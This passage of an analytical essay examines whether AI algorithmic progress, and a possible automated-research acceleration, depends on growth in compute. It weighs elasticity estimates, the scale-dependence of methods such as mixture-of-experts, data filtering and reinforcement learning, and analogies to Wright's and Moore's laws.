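If firms minimise their costs, the production function implies

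log(E/L) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data therefore estimates σ. The estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, the hundredfold increase in labour in the earlier example would raise research output about 35-fold.

They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which they took to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term for training compute, C:

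log(E/L) = σ · log(w/p) + (1 − σ) · log C + constant

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even a hundredfold increase in labour would add nothing without more experiments.

The same history produced opposite answers about whether compute and researchers can replace each other, because the price of research compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet firms spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of a given size relative to them became more expensive. If experiments of that size are the real input, firms spent more on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they need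 it and can't replace it.

| Version of the data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results with different compute prices as qualitatively similar. However, with those prices, even the simpler version gives an estimate of 0.89. This is below 1, which suggests that labour and compute are weak complements, but the margin of error includes 1.

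The data on research compute are the main weakness. According to press reports, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. A wrong ratio would distort the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. Assuming a fixed ratio is especially problematic for the experiments version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is no reason to prefer it.

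Adding training compute to the regression removed the whole effect, which is still one reason to take the near-frontier version seriously. If raw compute were the right input, σ should have stayed roughly the same. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and data from four firms, with wages and compute partly guessed, can't settle which is right.

### How much compute past discoveries took

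Another way to judge the need for large experiments is to look at how much compute researchers used to discover the methods now in use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper, where the paper gave enough information, and estimated the power of the hardware.

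Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and the largest ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, in several cases because they compute the same result more efficiently and researchers don't need to train a model to check them. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory across many chips, took almost no operations to develop, but its inventors used hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

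Barnett also finds that a legal cap on compute, set at the amount used to train GPT-2 or at the computing power of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The trend in his data is also relevant to the dispute over near-frontier experiments. The compute used for innovations that took a significant amount of it grew 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×), while the compute used for the largest training runs grew about 5× a year. Over five years, the compute behind a typical discovery, as a share of a frontier run, therefore fell to about a thirtieth of its starting value. If researchers had needed to keep their experiments near the frontier, the two growth rates should have been similar.

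But Barnett counted only the published experiments behind each innovation's first paper. He left out failed attempts, earlier work that the paper built on, and later tests at large scale, which often take much more compute. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will want those tests. He also had no data on methods that companies keep secret. His figures show how much compute researchers need to find a promising method, but establishing that the method is worth using in a frontier model may take much more.

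*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives more weight to large experiments. Josephson's team added several improvements to a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, while multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model uses, gave no gain in training. The team classed multi-query attention, like the Transformer, as an innovation that helps only in large models, and attributed perhaps 99% of historical gains to such innovations. Josephson infers that AI systems on fixed hardware would struggle to find the most valuable improvements.

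This inference assumes that a gain that grows with scale can't be seen in small experiments. The Transformer is a counterexample, because in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it was already six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Researchers could therefore recognise its advantage with little compute, even though most of its value came later. The Chinchilla rule fits Josephson's account much better, since developers had little to gain from it until their training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. His team also tested at only one scale and relied on published work for the rest of its classification.

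Josephson has a good answer to Davidson's point about the falling number of near-frontier runs. An experiment that a leading developer considers small may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers could afford a few years ago. Such experiments may be large enough to show which methods improve with scale. Developers could then do without near-frontier runs and still need a great deal of compute.

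### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of software making up for scarce hardware. Its Chinese developer faced American restrictions on advanced chips and used Nvidia's H800, a less powerful relative of the H100. DeepSeek reached the frontier with about a tenth of the chip time Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Josephson, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with about 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's model.

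Josephson credits three methods: a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier text, and arithmetic that uses fewer digits where precision matters less. He adds that the most important of these work best at large scale, although his team tested none of them. DeepSeek's run was itself large, except by the standards of its richest competitors. Its chip-hours amount to between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the utilisation rates Denain and Wu allow for. That is over a hundred times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed progress to 2023.

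DeepSeek also drew on research that other organisations had paid for. It had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and he suspects even this share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The model is therefore good evidence that a developer with fewer chips can use efficient methods, but it does little to show that researchers could keep finding such methods if everyone's compute stopped growing.

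OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so it seems at first to be a clearer case of software advancing without more compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, explains why OpenAI used less. If the company had kept making each model about a hundred times larger, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. It had also found that training models to reason gave similar improvements for much less compute.

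But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double the year it released GPT-5, so GPT-5 is not an example of progress on fixed compute.

### Is AI already speeding up research enough?

Because no developer has tried to improve its algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, economists have instead tried to measure the feedback loop from current data. Cunningham and colleagues look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff or chips. In their model this happens when

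return to research × research effort gained per capability point × capability points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The calculation assumes that both triple each year, so the return is 1. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises capability by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain progress without more compute, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

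The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

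The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives these thresholds:

| Assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | about 40% |
| 3× a year (Ho and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10× a year (Ho's 2026 guess) | about 7% |

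Research has already passed the threshold if Ho's guess is right and the fourfold gain is real, but it falls short in every row of the table if METR's survey is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as AI takes on more of the work.

Their condition also describes only the present mix of inputs. If labour grew a hundredfold while experimental compute stayed fixed, each further point of capability would probably add less to research, and an acceleration could soon fade. An early experiment by METR tentatively suggests this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce gains. This result comes from a single run of the agents, and newer models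 may do better.

Tadepalli (2026) reaches a more favourable result with a model in which AI must become able to do more research tasks and must also need less compute for the tasks it can already do. On his central estimates, both kinds of progress are fast enough, though efficiency only barely meets the requirement. He divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms) by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, which gives 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough. When he varied all the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, but he warns against reading this figure as a probability.

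His model leaves out experimental compute, as he acknowledges, so the 49% applies to a world where developers never run short of chips for experiments. Its elasticity of substitution describes how well different research tasks can replace one another, and uncertainty about its value accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in the outcome. In Whitfill and Wu's model, by contrast, the elasticity is between labour and compute, and its value can decide the outcome by itself.

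### What scale-dependence does to the argument

If many algorithms work better at larger scale, progress on fixed hardware should be slower than the historical record suggests. Forethought's doubling times for algorithmic efficiency, 7 months along the compute frontier and 13 months at fixed compute, allow a rough test. Dividing the growth rates they imply by Tadepalli's figure for research staff gives returns of about 1.4 at the frontier, which is high enough for an explosion, and 0.7 at fixed compute, which is not. The comparison is loose because Tadepalli prefers to measure the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Still, his central estimate is so close to the threshold that even a modest correction would matter.

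Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how progress could stop:

capability = min(A, C) · C

If training compute C is fixed at 10, raising algorithmic efficiency A from 3 to 10 raises capability from 30 to 100. Raising A further, from 10 to 1,000, does not increase capability, because the better algorithms need more compute than the developer has. Automated researchers might therefore discover excellent methods but lack the compute to use them.

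The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Developers may have found so many algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do such runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for ways to use what they had more efficiently, as academic researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues call this "directed technical change". On this account, past progress at fixed compute was slow partly because developers had little interest in it, and a large automated staff could do the work they neglected.

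Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes different algorithms worthwhile. If so, there may be another route to an explosion, in which automated researchers exploit a fresh set of methods. But this route requires an enormous increase in compute first, so software would still depend on hardware, and a jump in algorithmic efficiency would tend to follow a jump in compute.

### Experiments that could settle the question

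Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments, and the conflicting estimates published since then support that view. The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Randomisation would break the link between a firm's budget and the quality of its ideas, which is the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's historical data. Such an experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

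Doubling the staff is a poor way to estimate the elasticity. With equal weights, it raises research output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2, and no manager could guess the effect accurately enough to tell these cases apart. The differences become obvious only when labour grows about a hundredfold, which no company could arrange with human staff. A company could do it with AI agents, by giving some projects a hundred times as many as others while keeping the compute for experiments the same.

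Researchers would still need to check whether the agents' discoveries in such a trial work at full scale. They could rank new methods in small training runs and then see how well the ranking holds in much larger ones. If it holds, small experiments can guide frontier development and fixed hardware is less of an obstacle. Only a few developers have enough compute for the largest runs.

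## Whether gains from data, mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning depend on scale

If most improvements need large training runs, as the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule did, software will advance slowly on fixed hardware. Those two changes account for most of the progress up to 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. Developers have since relied heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, better data and reinforcement learning. Gains from mixture-of-experts seem to grow with scale, while some gains from data shrink. Nobody has measured reinforcement learning well enough to tell whether its gains depend on scale.

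### Sorting innovations by scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compare each new method with its predecessor at a lower and a higher level of compute. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at the higher level but helps little or does harm at the lower one.

| Innovation | Estimated gain | Class |
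|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20× to 50× | dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7× to 11× | dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 4.8× to 7× | dependent |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 1× | dependent |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.7× | independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | independent |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | 1× | independent |

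The largest gains are all in the compute-dependent group. But most estimates come from published comparisons at a single level of compute, which can't show whether a gain changes with scale. Some classifications depend on where developers find a method useful. For example, multi-query attention doesn't reduce training compute, but it saves memory when a model generates text, which matters more for large models. FlashAttention makes attention two to four times faster without reducing the number of operations, so it raises operations per dollar rather than algorithmic efficiency.

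The Transformer's range includes two levels of compute. In the original translation experiments, the smaller Transformer matched its best rival with about 1/23 of the compute, and a Transformer trained with seven times as much compute matched another rival with about 1/52. This rise in the compute saving is close to the slope Gundlach and colleagues measured against LSTMs, but it is weak support because the two rivals were different models.

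The paper reports tests at two model sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, though Josephson's article described tests at only one. The team trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured how many fewer steps a modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, the team used its best loss as the target instead.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
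|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the framework predicts. But the combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half, when by the paper's definition it should have stayed about the same.

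These results are too uncertain to show how any of the methods scale. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and the tests cover only the early part of training, since a full nanoGPT run takes about 600,000 steps. Two of the reported gains also conflict with the losses in the paper. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1×. Sparse attention's loss was 3.418, close to the 3.398 for rotary embeddings, for which the paper reports a gain of 1.35×.

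Sanderson and colleagues suggest that changing the attention mechanism may be what compute-dependent innovations have in common. Mixture-of-experts, which they didn't test, doesn't fit this pattern because it usually replaces a different part of the Transformer.

### Mixture-of-experts

In a Transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without using many more operations per token. One model from the Chinese company Ant Group has 17.5 billion parameters but uses about 0.85 billion of them for each token.

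Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates to put the gain from mixture-of-experts over a dense Transformer at 2×, because the router is hard to get working in small models. The appendix to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites several earlier comparisons that found gains of 2× or less, and one that found a larger gain but did not hold compute equal.

Studies designed to measure how the gain from mixture-of-experts changes with scale have found larger gains. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising above 40× beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates just over 7× at 10²² FLOP. Both find that the gain increases with compute. So does *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on Ant Group's models, which found an average gain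 of about 3× between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

#### How fast the gain grows

Tian and colleagues, who work at Ant Group, trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the gain. It depends on training compute, the size of the experts and the activation ratio, which is the share of experts that process each token. With an activation ratio of 3.1% and experts of about the best size, the formula gives

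gain ≈ 7.2 × (C / 10²²)^0.10

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the gain from mixture-of-experts by about 26%. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply a rise of only about 15%, since their gain takes a 100,000-fold increase in compute to double. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.5× for each tenfold increase. Mixture-of-experts therefore seems to depend on scale, but much less than the Transformer does.

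Tian and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and then tested it on a larger pair of models. They trained their 17.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but one pair isn't enough to confirm how fast the gain grows with scale.

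The two studies disagree substantially about how large the mixture-of-experts gain is. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives 4.6×, compared with Krajewski and colleagues' 20×. Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models, but adjusting the formula for that raises its estimate only to about 5.5×. The lower figure seems more reliable because Tian and colleagues tuned the dense and mixture-of-experts models separately and checked their prediction at a larger scale.

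The estimate of more than 40× also depends on extrapolating Krajewski and colleagues' formula to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where it predicts a loss of 1.37. The estimates of irreducible loss that Gundlach and colleagues collected are all higher, ranging from 1.68 to 2.01. Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to doubt the formula at that scale.

#### Why earlier work found the opposite

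A 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense models as they grow, and would fall behind above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to the study's use of 130 billion training tokens for every model size. That was too little data for the larger models, and mixture-of-experts models need longer training before they perform well. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the training data along with model size, the advantage widened.

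The gain also depends on having enough memory, because a chip or group of chips has to hold all the experts, including the ones a given token doesn't use. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, calculated the best number of experts for a model that must run on particular hardware:

| Training compute (FLOP) | One H100 chip | Eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 32 or more | 32 or more |
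| 10²² | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 16 |

If memory is fixed, a dense model eventually becomes a better choice than a mixture-of-experts model as training compute increases. A developer therefore gets the growing gain from mixture-of-experts only if the memory it has available grows along with its training compute.

#### What this does to the earlier totals

If Gundlach and colleagues had used 7× instead of 2× for mixture-of-experts, their total for 2023 would have been about 11,800× instead of 3,360×, roughly half of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. The scale-dependent share would have risen from 88% to 97%. But much of the extra gain comes from designs with many small experts, which researchers studied systematically only from 2024, so most of the extra gain belongs to 2024 and later.

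A growing gain from mixture-of-experts also means efficiency rises relative to a dense Transformer, a comparison in which Gundlach and colleagues found no growth. If training compute grows 5× a year, the two scaling studies imply that this gain grows 10% to 18% a year, even if developers don't change the design.

### How much of software progress is data progress

Some evidence supports Ho's suspicion that much of software progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better on most tests. Between the two releases, developers moved from loosely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, synthetic examples and material written by paid experts.

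This comparison is confounded because Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on much more text, which takes more compute. How much progress came from data also depends on what one measures, because developers choose data that resembles the tests they care about, including large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 might still do better on obscure web pages that nobody tests.

A fairer test would train old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this with one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and everything else about training except the data and the amount of compute. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText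 to UltraFineWeb.

The researchers trained models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare losses across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then calculated how much compute the newer recipes and datasets saved in reaching the same score:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
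| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The 15× in the bottom row comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. On a logarithmic scale, data contributes about two-thirds of the separate gains. The gain from data is well above the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for better data. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites the experiment when it acknowledges that new datasets could have a larger effect.

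#### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying 12.0× by 3.7× gives 44×, three times the joint gain. This seems to conflict with another of the experiment's results. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. If score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, effects that add in score should multiply in compute.

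Both results can be true because the 88% covers all 49 combinations, while the 15× compares only two: the oldest recipe with the oldest data, and the newest recipe with the newest data. If the newest pair scored lower than the sum of its separate effects, the fit across the grid would barely change. The other 12% of the variation could include this shortfall, although some of it is noise because the researchers trained each combination only once.

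When the two gains are combined, the new recipe also has to save compute from a lower starting level. Suppose the old recipe with old data reaches some score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. With new data, the old recipe reaches that score with a twelfth as much compute, about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the new recipe then reduced this by another 3.7×, the total gain would be 44×. The total is 15×, so the new recipe reduced it by only about 1.25×. Newer recipes therefore help less either at smaller scale or when the data is already good.

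The overlap is about as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues found between architectural changes. In both cases, multiplying the separate gains would overstate the total about threefold.

#### Whether the ratio holds at the frontier

The largest runs in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of Grok 4, and the relative contributions of data and model recipes could be very different at Grok 4's scale. Many changes to model recipes have little effect on a small run but stop a large one from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A developer might be unable to finish a large run without these changes, but a small experiment would show almost none of their benefit.

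Careful data selection may also help large models less. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from training on only the most useful text. A large model can learn much more, and if the developer filters too strictly, it has to train on the same text many times. The newer datasets in the experiment were also mostly better selections from the same collection of web pages. Developers can't keep improving a fixed collection indefinitely, though they might add synthetic data, which the experiment didn't cover.

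### Gains that shrink as compute grows

Studies of filtering support the idea that data selection matters less at scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) trained models with a lot of compute relative to the available data. With little compute, unfiltered web text gave worse results than filtered text, but the gap closed when large models were trained for long enough. Mohri concludes that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all.

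*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal in models that learn from images and their captions. A standard filter that kept about 10% of the data improved average accuracy by 7.5% in a short training run. As training continued, the advantage shrank, and eventually the filtered data gave worse results than the unfiltered data. In the longer runs, the model saw each remaining example about 32 times and learned less from each repetition.

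In both studies, compute grew while the pool of data stayed limited. If developers could collect good data as fast as they added compute, filtering might remain useful. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* suggests that the reversal might come much later with a pool ten times as large. The gain from filtering therefore seems to depend on the amount of compute per piece of available text, not on compute alone.

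Some new optimisers also have a smaller advantage in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers in models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that some were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. After careful tuning, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest.

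Part of the original advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW, which would exaggerate a new method's gain at any scale. But the decline from 1.4× to 1.1× remained after tuning. If the decline continued at the same rate, the advantage would disappear at about 3 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model, but it could level off.

New optimisers differ in whether their advantage over AdamW lasts as models grow. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that one group of methods beat AdamW in small models when each update used a large amount of data, but lost that advantage in larger models. Two others, MARS and AdEMAMix, were still well ahead of AdamW in a model with 720 million parameters.

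Methods whose gains shrink with scale create a negative link between compute and algorithmic efficiency, because a developer who adopts one and then scales up will see the measured efficiency gain fall. This effect is small for the optimisers, since a gain of 1.4× can fall only to 1× before the developer goes back to the old method. The Transformer's gain grows with scale and has no such limit, so growing gains are likely to dominate the total even if shrinking ones are more common.

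### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The training makes a model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Forethought says this method has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the past few years.

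Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model solves 81% of the tasks at least once and can learn from them. If the chance is 0.1%, it solves only 1.6% of the tasks, and nearly all the compute goes to attempts it can't learn from. A somewhat better base model could therefore gain far more from the same reinforcement learning.

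Forethought cites reports that small models learn too narrow a range of behaviours from this training and stop improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer. It thinks the gains probably depend on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive.

However, a capable base model doesn't necessarily need more compute. Better data can raise the initial success rate, and a developer can start with easier tasks that a weaker model sometimes solves. If small models fail only because they start with too little ability, the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on effective compute, so better data or algorithms could make it work at a scale where it had previously failed.

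#### Why nobody has measured it cleanly

The best-known estimate, by Ho and Berg in 2025, is that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a 10× increase in pre-training compute, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Reasoning models also use much more compute to produce each answer, which the figure leaves out. The estimate is a single number, and nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with the base model's training compute.

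To plot how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale, researchers would need a score that a base model can also reach without it. On hard mathematics problems, there may be no base model large enough to reach that score. They would also have to vary the compute used for both the base model and reinforcement learning, because the best amount for reinforcement learning may depend on the amount used for the base model.

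Choosing a test is another obstacle. Reinforcement learning may be most valuable when it improves performance on tasks unlike those in training, but Forethought knows of no clear public proposal for measuring this. If the test resembles the training tasks, small models could show large gains despite learning little of general use.

Reinforcement learning also comes after data selection, pre-training and a middle stage of training on more specialised data, all of which affect how much the model can learn from reinforcement learning. Researchers could use the same earlier stages for every model size, but those stages might suit some sizes better than others. Tuning them separately for each size would make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

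## Whether past data can separate compute from better algorithms

Controlled experiments on AI training methods use models far smaller than those at the frontier, so researchers studying frontier progress mostly rely on the dates, scores and estimated training compute of released models. In these data, compute has nearly always grown as algorithms improved, which makes it hard to tell how much one depends on the other.

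Suppose efficiency depends partly on the date and partly on compute:

log A = m·t + w·log C

Suppose the logarithm of training compute grows by the same amount, h, every year. The logarithm of algorithmic efficiency then grows by m + w·h a year, where m is the growth that would happen without any growth in compute and w is the strength of the link to compute. Past data can determine only this sum, not m and w separately. For example, if efficiency grows 3× a year and compute 4.1×, growth in compute might account for none of the efficiency gains (w = 0) or all of them (w = 0.78).

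Compute growth is a little uneven in practice, so a regression can estimate m and w separately. But their margins of error widen by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between time and the logarithm of compute. Compared with no correlation, the margins are 1.7 times as wide at a correlation of 0.8 and seven times as wide at 0.99.

### The same problem in other technologies

People who forecast the cost of manufactured goods have faced this problem for decades. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The difference matters for policy because a government could make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them if Wright's law is right, but not if Moore's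 law is.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and other laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two might be hard to distinguish. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate h:

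cost = B · e^(−mt)

cumulative production = x₀ · e^(ht)

Here B and x₀ are constants. Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/h)

This is Wright's law, even though production did not lower the cost. If m is 0.10 and h is 0.25, each doubling of cumulative production will appear to cut costs by 24%. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the Wright's law exponents they measured were close to m/h.

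Better tests of forecast accuracy don't solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law based on time and the law based on cumulative production usually made forecast errors in the same direction and of similar size. A model that combined both variables fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. They concluded that telling the laws apart would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few.

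Moore's law and Wright's law can also describe the decline in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A forecaster who expects this compute to halve every eight months is applying Moore's law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is closer to Wright's law because it attributes most of the measured decline to growth in compute.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

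*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) found many cases of uneven growth in American military production during the Second World War. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September. Monthly output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

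The war also reduced the problem of reverse causation. Normally, lower prices lead people to buy more, so falling costs can cause production to grow. Suppose that costs fall 5% a year with time alone, that demand would grow 5% a year at constant prices, and that each 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%. Production then grows about 10% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show costs falling 29% with each doubling, even though production has no effect on cost. During the war, demand depended mainly on what the armed forces needed in battle, so Lafond and colleagues could treat it as largely independent of cost.

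They combined three sets of data:

| Data | Series analysed | Correlation between time and cumulative production | Share of cost decline due to time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit (mostly aircraft) | 152 | 0.81 | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.59 | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 0.86 | 54% |

Time and experience therefore contributed roughly equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The evidence is strongest for labour. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The split also depends on assumptions about how much firms had produced before the war, and under some of these assumptions the share due to time rises to about 70%.

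Even this unusually good evidence doesn't show why experience lowered costs. Cumulative production may be a proxy for anything that grew along with it, including research, for which Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data by product. The shares aren't evidence about AI, but the study shows that a convincing separation requires a large change in one input, caused by something outside the system and followed by a reversal or a plateau.

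AI has had no comparable shock. Its training compute has grown steadily, and better algorithms probably contribute to that growth by making chips more valuable to developers. The clearest break in the record is in capability. Ho and colleagues' benchmark study found that the yearly rise in the best available score nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout and their average estimate of its effect is right, efficiency growth must have increased from about 1.6× to 12× a year. That would mean efficiency growth can speed up a great deal without faster growth in training compute.

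But the break is weak evidence. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The models that advanced the frontier from late 2024 also used extra compute to reason before answering, which training compute figures don't include. And estimates of training compute since 2024 are poor, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency could come from compute that nobody outside the companies has counted.

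### Developers choose their compute

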